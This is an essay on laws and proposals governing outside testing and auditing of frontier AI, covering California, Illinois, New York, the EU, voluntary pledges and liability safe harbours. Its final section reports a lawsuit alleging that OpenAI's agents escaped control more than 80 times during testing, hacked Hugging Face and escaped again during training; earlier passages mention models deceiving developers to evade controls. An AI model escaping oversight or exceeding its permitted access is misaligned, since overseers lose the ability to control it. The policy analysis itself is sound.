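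The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its strictest duties on companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

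The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess these risks. When the company releases a model, it must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part. Neither rule requires Alder to hire a tester, so it could comply by disclosing that no outsider examined Alder-3.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a broader objection in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). A company could in effect write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also abandon a commitment by publishing a new framework. The law requires the company to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days, which may embarrass it but doesn't prevent the change.

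A promise in the framework has legal force while it remains there. If Alder writes that an outside tester will get 20 business days with every new model and then allows four, it has broken the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty. Alder's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the framework vague, since a promise of only "appropriate external input" would be hard to break.

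State officials also learn little that would help them notice a broken promise. Alder sends them a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months, and reports critical safety incidents within 15 days. Most reportable incidents involve a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack caused no reported injuries, so it is unclear whether a similar attack would be reportable.

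The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. AI changes so quickly that early rules could entrench the wrong precautions, while waiting could leave society exposed. The law lets developers design their own precautions and relies on public bodies to verify their claims. But Alder writes both the framework and the account of how well it followed the framework. ARI expects the state to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases unless third parties verify such accounts. That seems right for anything that happens out of public view. SB 53 doesn't require Alder to use a third-party tester, and any tester it does use has only an advisory role.

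### Rules for auditors whom nobody has to hire

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about AI auditors. Under one of them, only auditors on a state register may offer a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

This definition probably covers an auditor who checks whether Alder follows its SB 53 framework. It may not cover a tester who tries to get past Alder-3's biological safeguard, unless a state law requires that safeguard. Much of the testing that matters most for frontier AI could therefore fall outside the register.

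For covered audits, the independence rules address several of the conflicts of interest that arise when a developer hires its own tester:

- An auditor may not take the job if it has a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. This would probably exclude the former Alder engineer with $2 million in shares.
- An auditor may not assess its own work, so a firm that helped to design Alder's safeguard could not audit it.
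- An auditor may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- People working on the audit may not seek a job with the developer until their part in it is over.

The last rule is weaker than in an earlier version of the bill, which barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor can apply for a job at Alder days after finishing the audit. The law also leaves the main conflict of interest in place, because a reasonable fee from the audited company does not count as a forbidden interest. Alder may still choose, pay and replace its auditor.

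The audit report must describe each deficiency and, where appropriate, how to correct it. It must also list any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which makes part of AEF-1's requirements for testers a legal duty. The auditor must give the report to the audited company, but AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. An auditor could therefore report that Alder ignores its own framework without any official ever finding out.

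California's Government Operations Agency supervises registered auditors. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The board has long experience with conflicts of interest but presumably much less with AI.

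Under SB 813, the agency can designate auditors that show expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations (IVOs), a higher status than that of other auditors. In an earlier version of the bill, private bodies chosen by the attorney general would have certified models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against injury claims (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Fathom, which promoted that idea, also sponsored the bill, according to the California Assembly. Legislators dropped certification and the help it gave developers in court when they replaced the attorney general with a new state commission. They later replaced the commission with the agency. A court may still consider an audit, but the audit does not decide the case.

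The enacted law does not require developers to hire an IVO or auditors to become one. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. It must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but it does not have to report what it found at Alder.

The agency has real power over the testers. It must draw up procedures for suspending or ending a tester's designation, and the grounds it must consider include poor documentation, conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity. It must also set up working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to advise on the criteria. The engineers know things that officials don't, but their employers would benefit from criteria that favour quick and predictable audits.

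The two laws thus supervise testers but give them little authority, so an IVO is an adviser with an official credential. The credential could still help a hospital choose between two reports on Alder-3, and legislators would already have a group of credentialed testers if they later decided to require testing.

### What Executive Order N-9-26 changed

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought forward some of their deadlines in California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. The order sets a deadline of 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria and 1 December 2027 for the auditor register. Summaries disagree about these dates, and a law firm's account on Mondaq gives both dates as the deadline for the register.

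| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish IVO criteria and application procedures | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the auditor register | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Stop unregistered auditors from selling covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

For 13 months, then, California may have a register that auditors can lawfully ignore. Buyers could still ask why an auditor had not registered.

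The order also asked the agency to study four possible changes to the law by 16 November 2026: requiring large developers to admit IVOs to their laboratories for periodic audits, having outsiders verify the frameworks and reports that companies file, requiring frontier models to have a "kill switch" that an IVO would check regularly, and widening the duty to report losses of control. The order did not itself require developers to do any of these things.

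### What the November report recommends

The agency's answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would give the state and outside testers much larger roles. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, and outsiders would have to test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment.

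The state would license IVOs and could revoke their licences. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would turn the state's standards into test procedures, conduct ongoing assessments and give regulators unredacted findings. An official would then learn that Alder-3's safeguard fails in one in twenty determined attempts, even if Alder wanted to keep this private.

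This is close to the regulatory market that Clark and Hadfield proposed, and Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report. But the report suggests that the state consider assigning testers itself, whereas Clark and Hadfield wanted developers to choose and testers to compete. Assignment would protect a strict tester from losing its client, but it would also remove some of the pressure to find cheaper and faster methods, which was the main attraction of the market.

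Another recommendation could discourage careful testing. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would add a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing cluster. If the surcharge were 10 percent, choosing a $500,000 evaluation over a $1 million one would save Alder $550,000 instead of $500,000. A flat annual charge on developers would raise the money without increasing what they save by choosing cheaper tests.

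The emergency power, the largest change in who can order action, would let officials halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. They might, for example, block Alder-3's biology functions but let hospitals keep using it for scheduling. They could not recall copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

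Most failed tests would not be emergencies. A safeguard that fails in one in twenty attempts may need repair before release but pose no imminent threat. Legislators would have to decide whether such a result delays the release, triggers a fine or is only kept on file. If a release required a pass, the IVO would become a licensed decision-maker. If officials only had to receive the report, the IVO would be a required reviewer, although writing the test procedures would still give it a good deal of control over the standard.

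The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and letting the state limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. It covers only catastrophic risk, not harms such as discrimination and job losses. The experts argue that testers trained on catastrophic risk would later make it easier to test for other harms.

All of this is still advice, but legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports his promise to act quickly. In the statement that CalMatters quotes, he commits to "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" but does not mention compulsory testing. The quotation may have left it out, but without regular testing,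 officials with shutdown authority would depend on developers to tell them when to use it.

### Illinois and New York

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires major frontier developers to undergo independent third-party audits every year, according to Fox-Sowell's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California regulates auditors but does not require audits.

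An annual audit is better suited to the rules on who may copy Alder-3's weights, which may stay the same for a year, than to the model's filters, which Alder may change every few weeks. If changes are spread evenly over the year, each will go an average of six months before the next annual audit. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues wanted a review after each major release. The standard an auditor applies matters as much as the timing, because an auditor who only checks whether Alder follows its own framework could give it a clean report even if that framework is very weak.

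Illinois law requires major developers to use auditors. This gives developers a reason to cooperate, but an auditor would need additional authority to stop a release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. ARI praised the version that the state legislature passed in 2025 because it required companies to have reasonable protections instead of just describing whatever they had. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, which is faster than California's present law requires. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law does not require developers to hire outside auditors, so the role of testers remains advisory.

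### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Its strictest requirements apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by attacking their safeguards, and to reduce the risks. It doesn't specify whether the developer or an outsider runs the tests.

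The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills this gap for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the independent tests if it can show that the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if it has searched properly and found no suitable evaluators. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days.

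The exception for failed searches is realistic because there are only a few dozen testing organisations in the world, but it also gives Alder a reason to search badly. Alder could announce the work during a holiday, offer a low fee, or demand a combination of skills no tester has. Staff at the European Commission's AI Office, which receives the developer's safety report on each model, would have to notice that the search was not serious.

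The Commission also has its own powers, which it has been able to use since August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

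Alder therefore chooses the tester for its routine evaluation, but it can't choose the experts the Commission sends if that evaluation leaves doubts. This resembles the recommendation by Stein and colleagues that public bodies be directly involved in the most critical tests. The threat of a second evaluation could also make the first tester report more honestly, much as back-checks did in Gujarat. Both the public involvement and the deterrent depend on how often the Commission uses its powers. The Code requires the tester's review, but only the Commission can order action on what the tester finds.

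### Promises to the White House and between companies

At the federal level, American developers have mostly made promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, appoint an external auditor and set up a board committee. No court can enforce the accord. California Governor Gavin Newsom criticized the federal approach as "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse".

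An external auditor of Alder's internal controls could find its procedure for approving releases sound even though Alder-3's biological safeguard is weak. A board committee may be well placed to order a repair, since it can overrule managers who want to meet a release date. But directors usually answer to shareholders, who may gain more than they lose from a risky release.

Two companies have also promised to embed third-party evaluators, who would work inside the company with continuing access. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down and committed his company to embedding evaluators whether or not others did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Continuing access would solve one of SecureBio's problems with Astra, because an embedded team would not have to learn about a model in the last few days before release. The team could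 also watch how staff respond to an early warning sign.

An embedded evaluator who spends two years alongside Alder's engineers may start to share their assumptions, and Alder can still end the arrangement. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of its assessors' teams. Unless the contract protects publication and fixes the term in advance, an embedded evaluator is an unusually well-informed adviser rather than an independent overseer.

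California's SB 53 gives companies a way to make such promises binding. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote its pledge into its published framework in specific terms, the law would require the company to keep it. The company could later remove the pledge, but it would have to publish a justification. Readers can partly judge how firm a pledge is by checking whether it appears in the framework.

Congress could replace these arrangements with a national law. The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so it gives testers no authority and imposes no duties on developers. When Newsom issued his order in September, CalMatters considered federal regulation unlikely. The effect of a national law would depend largely on whether it overrides stricter state laws. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum, while ARI's criticism of SB 53 was directed at making it the national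 standard.

### The dispute over mandatory audits

Supporters of mandatory audits point out that a voluntary system examines only the companies that agree to take part, so a developer with something to hide can stay out and leave its promises unchecked. At a hearing on an early version of AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to audited accounts, without which businesses "would not work", according to Citizen Portal. The comparison is fair about the demand for audits, since investors want a check on figures that managers write themselves. It is weaker on method, because accountants have had generations to agree on how to count money, while AI testers still disagree about how to attack a safeguard.

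The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of that disagreement. Its representative called the bill "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, and feared that a register would spread inconsistent audits and create distrust. The final law added stronger independence rules, and SB 813 requires the state to develop criteria for IVOs, but neither can make the underlying science more mature. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

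This is a good argument against treating a pass as proof of safety, but a weaker one against requiring the test. A recorded attack that gets past Alder-3's safeguard is useful evidence even if nobody can agree on a passing score. Legislators could require outside evaluations and disclosure to officials now, and add a pass mark only where testers have a reliable method.

Suppose a law covers eight developers that each make four major releases a year, and each release needs separate evaluations of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. That makes 96 evaluations a year. At $1 million and two staff-years each, they would cost $96 million and occupy 192 specialists. These figures are invented, but they suggest that cost and the shortage of testers are not equally strong objections.

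Each developer would pay $12 million a year. This is 2.4 percent of revenue for a company that just meets SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, but 0.06 percent for one with revenue of $20 billion. Cost is therefore a serious objection to extending the duty to small companies, but a weak objection to applying it to the leading developers. They may care far more about delay, because an evaluation that takes 20 business days could let a rival release first. A law that also applies to their rivals would reduce this disadvantage, though not against developers it does not cover.

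The 192 specialists would be harder to find, because they would need skills in different fields and developers, government institutes and testing firms would all compete to hire them. If a law required all 96 evaluations at once, some testers would probably cut corners or send inexperienced staff. Supporters can reply that firms won't train people until they expect steady work, so waiting for enough testers could delay the requirement indefinitely. A start date two or three years ahead would help, as would covering only the most severe risks at first. The audit requirement that legislators removed from SB 53 would have given the field more than four years to prepare.

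Critics also worry that compulsory audits will become a formality, as they did under Gujarat's old system. An AI developer could likewise buy the cheapest acceptable audit, file the certificate and continue as before. The public might then be worse off than without audits, because people would ask fewer questions once a developer had a certificate.

Gujarat's reform, which stopped factories from choosing their own auditors and added back-checks, suggests how to avoid this outcome. An American state that requires audits without changing how auditors are chosen, paid and followed up would copy Gujarat's old system. California's November recommendations partly improve on that system, since they would send unredacted findings to officials and raise the possibility of the state assigning auditors. They would be stronger with a budget for repeating some of the evaluations.

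### Who does what under each regime

The table leaves out two laws that resemble SB 53. New York's law adds a dedicated state office, and Illinois's makes auditors required reviewers rather than advisers.

| Question | SB 53 | AB 1405 and SB 813 | November 2026 recommendations | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | White House Accord and embedding pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Enacted; the state is still preparing the register and IVO criteria | Not binding | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Voluntary |
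| Who sets the standard? | The developer | State law and industry standards, depending on the audit | The state; IVOs turn the standards into tests | The EU, with details left to the code and the developer | Mainly the company |
| Who tests? | The developer, and outsiders if it wants them | Registered auditors, some of them IVOs, if anyone hires them | Licensed IVOs | The developer, outside evaluators under the code, and the Commission or its experts | The company and outside auditors or evaluators |
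| Who chooses the tester? | The developer | The developer | Possibly the state | The developer for routine tests; the Commission for its own | The company |
| Who sees the findings? | The developer; the public and the state get summaries | The developer | The developer and state regulators | The developer and the AI Office | The company, and others if it agrees |
| Who can order action? | Nobody can halt a release; the attorney general can seek penalties | Nobody, on the strength of an audit alone | The state, immediately in an emergency | The Commission | The company's managers and board |
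| Who supervises the tester? | Nobody | The Government Operations Agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | The state, through licences | The Commission for its own experts; no licensing body for others | Nobody with legal powers over testers |
| Tester's position | Adviser | Adviser with an official credential | Required reviewer, or licensed decision-maker if release requires a pass | Required reviewer under the code, with exceptions | Adviser |

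## How passing a test affects the developer's liability

Courts usually become involved only after someone has been hurt. If an outside tester approved Alder-3 before the accident, its developer, Alder, will want to use the approval in its defence, and legislators have to decide how much it should help. Too much protection may leave injured people without compensation and gives Alder less reason to be careful, but if passing offers no protection, Alder has one less reason to invite a tester.

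### Negligence and strict liability

People who sue over an injury or damaged property usually rely on tort law, which in the United States is mostly state law made by judges. Under negligence, Alder pays if it failed to take reasonable care and could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Under strict liability, which American courts often apply to defective products, Alder pays even if it was careful.

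Suppose a safeguard costs Alder 10 and cuts the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 2 percent, and an accident would cost other people 200. The safeguard lowers the expected harm from 20 to 4. Because that reduction of 16 is greater than the safeguard's cost of 10, a court would probably expect a reasonable company to install it.

If courts work perfectly, both negligence and strict liability give Alder a reason to use the safeguard. Without it, Alder pays 20 on average under either rule. With it, Alder pays an average of 10 under negligence, because a careful company owes no damages, and 14 under strict liability, because Alder also pays for the accidents that still happen.

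A test result matters most under negligence, where the dispute is largely about how careful Alder was. Under strict liability, a pass might help show that the product was not defective, but Alder's care is not in itself a defence. Plaintiffs can bring both kinds of claim in the same suit. Florida's attorney general included claims for negligence, gross negligence and strict liability in a ten-count suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The suit cites a mass shooting whose accused gunman allegedly used ChatGPT.

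### What a pass could count for in court

A legislature can give a passed audit no legal effect, let courts treat it as evidence of reasonable care, or make it a safe harbour that blocks certain claims. It can also create a rebuttable presumption, which is stronger than ordinary evidence because the court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless someone proves otherwise.

| Effect of a pass | What Alder gains | What an injured person can still do |
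|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Sue as if no audit had taken place |
| Evidence of care | The judge or jury may take the audit into account | Argue that the audit was poor or that Alder ignored its warnings |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court starts by assuming that Alder was careful | Win by proving that it was not |
| Safe harbour | The court dismisses the claims it covers | Sue only if an exception applies |

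A test report can hurt Alder in court as well as help it. In the earlier example, Alder added a filter after a bad report on its biological safeguard but did not ask for a retest. Alder could use the report to show the jury that it had hired an outside tester, and the injured people could use it to show that Alder knew about the weakness and never checked the fix. Under a full safe harbour, a jury might never see the report.

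### How SB 813 lost its presumption

An early version of California's SB 813, the law on independent verification organisations, would have given developers much stronger protection than the final version does. Under the early version, as CalMatters describes it, a court hearing a lawsuit over injury or property damage would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The private certifiers would have served renewable three-year terms, and each would have needed a plan for reducing specific risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape.

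The certificate had to be valid when the injury happened. A certifier could withdraw it from a model that no longer met its requirements, and the developer would have lost the presumption for later injuries. But the certifier would first have had to discover the problem. If Alder weakened a filter in March and the certifier next checked the model in September, people injured in between would still have faced the presumption.

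Legislators replaced the presumption with a much weaker provision. If someone sues a company over harm caused by an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit under the enacted law "is relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. The law firm writing on Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The clause may change little, because a judge might well have let Alder present a competent audit anyway. It also leaves the courts with some practical questions. Jurors might wonder whether a company without an audit was careless, even though California does not require one. A superficial audit might also count almost as much as a thorough one if jurors cannot tell them apart.

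The law could also make some developers wary of audits. Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so someone injured in 2035 might obtain a list of the deficiencies an auditor found at Alder in 2029. The prospect of a lawsuit gives Alder a good reason to fix everything on that list, and it has little to fear from the list if it does. But while audits remain voluntary, Alder's lawyers may advise it to choose a narrow audit or to skip one altogether.

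### Ball's case for a safe harbour

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes more protection for developers than any version of SB 813 described here. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the bill's sponsor. Under his voluntary version of Clark and Hadfield's regulatory market, a developer could join a licensed private body that sets standards and audits its members every year. In return, certified developers would be immune from all tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. If a criminal used Alder-3 to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner could sue the criminal but not Alder.

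The protection has several limits:

- It does not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
- It does not cover the developer's own use of a model, such as an internal test from which an agent escapes.
- It does not affect duties under statutes, such as consumer protection and civil rights laws.
- A developer loses it if the private body withdraws its certificate or the government revokes that body's licence.

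If a certifying body lost its licence, every company it had certified would lose its liability protection. Ball hopes this will stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body, since one company's disaster could end the protection for all of them.

Ball mainly argues that AI is becoming a platform, like electricity or the telephone network. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer commits a crime with a computer that runs on its electricity. Liability for negligence also depends on what a company could reasonably foresee, and people can use a general-purpose intelligence for almost any kind of wrongdoing. Ball therefore fears that courts would hold developers liable for far too much.

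Ball also doubts that courts would set good standards. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so judges rarely set a precedent. Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money, so if a small company built a reckless agent on Anthropic's model, they might sue Anthropic even if it was less to blame. A single bad ruling could also set back American developers in their competition with China. Ball points out that expanding liability caused a panic in insurance markets in the 1980s, when makers of vaccines, aeroplanes and sports equipment struggled to get cover.

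The comparison with utilities is only partly convincing. A telephone company cannot easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, whereas Alder can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious accounts. Ball himself lists such measures among the tasks that only the developer can take primary responsibility for. He would reply that the private body can require these measures and understands them better than a jury does. His reply depends on the body being strict, which is doubtful when developers choose it and can leave.

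The exception for gross negligence does not cover ordinary carelessness. Releasing Alder-3 without retesting its filter might be careless without being reckless, and people hurt by the resulting misuse could recover nothing from Alder. The criminal who misused the model will often be unable to pay. Ball notes that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under a federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. This is a good argument for a compensation fund, but his outline does not include one.

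The government might also hesitate to revoke a private body's licence. If one body had certified three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would punish two companies for the third one's failure. The body would risk little except its future fees. A legislature could make each body deposit money that it would forfeit for negligent work, or replace the bodies with insurers, as Weil proposes.

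Ball is open to weaker protection. The safe harbour could cover only incidents below a set size, such as $500 million in property damage, and developers would get either a rebuttable presumption or no protection for larger ones. Alternatively, a rebuttable presumption could replace the safe harbour for all claims, though he expects some developers would then decline to join.

### When a pass makes carelessness profitable

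We can use the example of the safeguard that costs 10 to see how much protection from liability is too much. Suppose that Alder is strictly liable and can pay in full. A careful developer, which has the safeguard, always passes the test, and a careless one, which lacks it, passes 90 percent of the time. A developer that fails still releases its model and remains fully liable, while one that passes keeps a fraction *k* of its liability. A pass gives a full safe harbour if *k* = 0 and has no legal effect if *k* = 1.

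A careful developer expects to pay 4*k* in damages. A careless one expects to pay 20*k* when it passes and 20 when it fails, for an average of 18*k* + 2. Care therefore reduces Alder's expected damages by

(18*k* + 2) − 4*k* = 2 + 14*k*.

Alder's saving from the safeguard exceeds its cost of 10 only if *k* is above 8/14, or about 0.57. If a pass removes half of Alder's liability, the safeguard saves Alder 9, so Alder is better off skipping it. With a full safe harbour, the safeguard saves Alder only 2, although it still prevents 16 of harm.

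The threshold depends on how well the test detects carelessness.

| Share of careless developers that pass | Share of liability that must remain after a pass |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 62.5% |
| 90% | More than 57% |
| 70% | More than 40% |
| 50% | More than 0% |
| 40% | None |

A full safe harbour could thus work with a test that catches more than half of careless developers, because the fear of failing would make developers careful. Few tests of frontier models could be relied on to catch that many for every important risk. A legislature could also increase what a developer loses by failing. With the original test and a full safe harbour, taking care would be worthwhile only if a developer that failed lost more than 80 on top of its liability, for example through a delayed release.

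A similar calculation shows what a rebuttable presumption might do under negligence, where a careful developer owes nothing. Here *k* is the share of cases in which injured people prove that a developer that passed the test was careless. Being careful saves Alder money when 18*k* + 2 is greater than 10, so injured people have to succeed in more than 44 percent of those cases. That will be hard if Alder holds all the records. A presumption would do less damage to Alder's incentive to be careful if it came with a duty to give injured people the full audit report.

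### Developers that cannot pay

Removing the safe harbour does not always solve the problem. Suppose a pass has no effect on liability, but the developer has assets of only 80. After an accident that costs others 200, it pays 80 and goes bankrupt. Its expected payment is 8 without the safeguard and 1.6 with it. The safeguard saves the developer 6.4 but costs 10, so the developer skips it. Liability alone would make the safeguard worthwhile only if the developer had assets of more than 125.

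Leading AI companies could pay for many ordinary accidents, but no company could pay for a pandemic started with its model's help. Ball's optional threshold would restore liability for the largest disasters, which developers are least able to pay for in full.

Ball cites Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) to support the point that judges can adapt the law as new harms appear. Shavell, an economist who studies law, compared liability with safety rules imposed in advance and concluded that each makes up for weaknesses in the other. Liability works badly when a company cannot pay for the harm or can expect to escape a lawsuit because victims are scattered or cannot trace the cause. Rules set in advance do not depend on the company's wealth or on anyone suing. But officials often know less about the danger than the company does, and it costs money to apply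 rules to everyone, including companies that would never have caused harm.

If Alder's engineers know about a weakness that no standard test covers, the prospect of paying damages gives Alder a reason to fix it. If passing the test gave Alder a full safe harbour from liability, it would have much less reason to do more than the test requires. On Shavell's reasoning, meeting a standard should therefore not automatically end liability.

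The example shows how the two can work together. Keep the developer's assets at 80, but suppose that a failed test now blocks the release and costs the developer *P* in lost profit. A careless developer expects to lose 0.9 × 8 + 0.1*P*, while a careful one pays 10 for the safeguard and expects to pay 1.6 in damages. Care pays when

7.2 + 0.1*P* > 11.6, that is, when *P* > 44.

If a pass also gave the developer a full safe harbour, *P* would have to exceed 100. Liability that remains after a pass does not deter carelessness by itself, but it more than halves the loss that the developer must face from the test.

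### Rules for developers and for the firms that adapt their models

When another company builds a product on Alder-3, legislators also have to decide which of the two companies must meet a safety standard. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse this choice with a game between a general-purpose developer, such as Alder, and a firm that adapts its model for a particular use. Suppose that the second firm, Birch, turns Alder-3 into an assistant for hospitals. The game has four steps:

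1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for Alder, for Birch or for both.
2. Alder and Birch bargain over how to share the revenue.
3. Alder raises the model's safety from zero to a level *a*, or withdraws.
4. Birch raises it further to a final level *s*, or withdraws. If either firm withdraws, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, only safety varies, and customers pay more for a safer product. Revenue equals the product's safety level, *s*, and the two firms split it equally. If Alder contributes *a* of that safety and Birch contributes the rest, Alder earns *s*/2 − *a*² and Birch earns *s*/2 − (*s* − *a*)². The squared terms mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. Without rules, each firm adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5.

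Suppose that Birch alone has to reach 0.49, slightly less than the product would have reached anyway. Alder can skip safety work entirely, because it knows that Birch must make up the difference or give up the product. Birch does all the work because it still makes a tiny profit, but it stops at 0.49. The table applies the paper's formulas to an equal split of revenue.

| Minimum safety level | Alder's safety work | Final safety | Alder's profit | Birch's profit |
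|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 for Birch | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for Birch | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for Birch | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for Alder | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for Alder and 1.00 for Birch | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.30 changes nothing, because Alder would earn less by leaving the work to Birch. Any minimum for Birch between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than it would be without a rule. Bargaining does not remove this problem. In the paper's worked example with a minimum of 0.49, the firms choose the revenue split that maximizes their combined profit, and final safety is again 0.49. Alder does almost as much safety work as before but takes about 88 percent of the revenue, leaving Birch with no profit.

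Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum has this effect in every game of this simple kind where both firms get a share of the revenue. They also find the same effect in simulations where the firms invest in performance as well as safety.

Requiring both firms to do a minimum amount of safety work can raise both safety and profits. Each firm would gain if both did more safety work, but Birch moves last and would save money by doing less than it had promised. A binding rule lets Alder rely on Birch's promise. This could explain why some companies ask for regulation, although a company may also want rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

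The model assumes that the regulator detects every violation and that customers pay for safety. The second assumption is doubtful for protection against bioterrorism, because few customers would pay extra for it. If safety earned no revenue, Alder would do no safety work without a rule, so a weak rule for Birch could not reduce Alder's safety work.

Liability could have a similar effect to these minimum levels. If courts held only Birch responsible for injuries, Alder might leave expensive safety work to Birch, even where Alder could do it more cheaply. Ball's safe harbour would release Alder from claims over users' misuse but require it to meet a private body's standard. That standard would have to be strict enough to secure the care that liability would otherwise encourage.

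### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people, rather than on negligence or strict liability.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public with assurances that it monitored its experimental models and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, removed protections during experiments and missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which resembles an argument for negligence. It supports its nuisance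 claim by arguing that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that the higher figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened security, an agent allegedly escaped during training. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before reviewers intervened.

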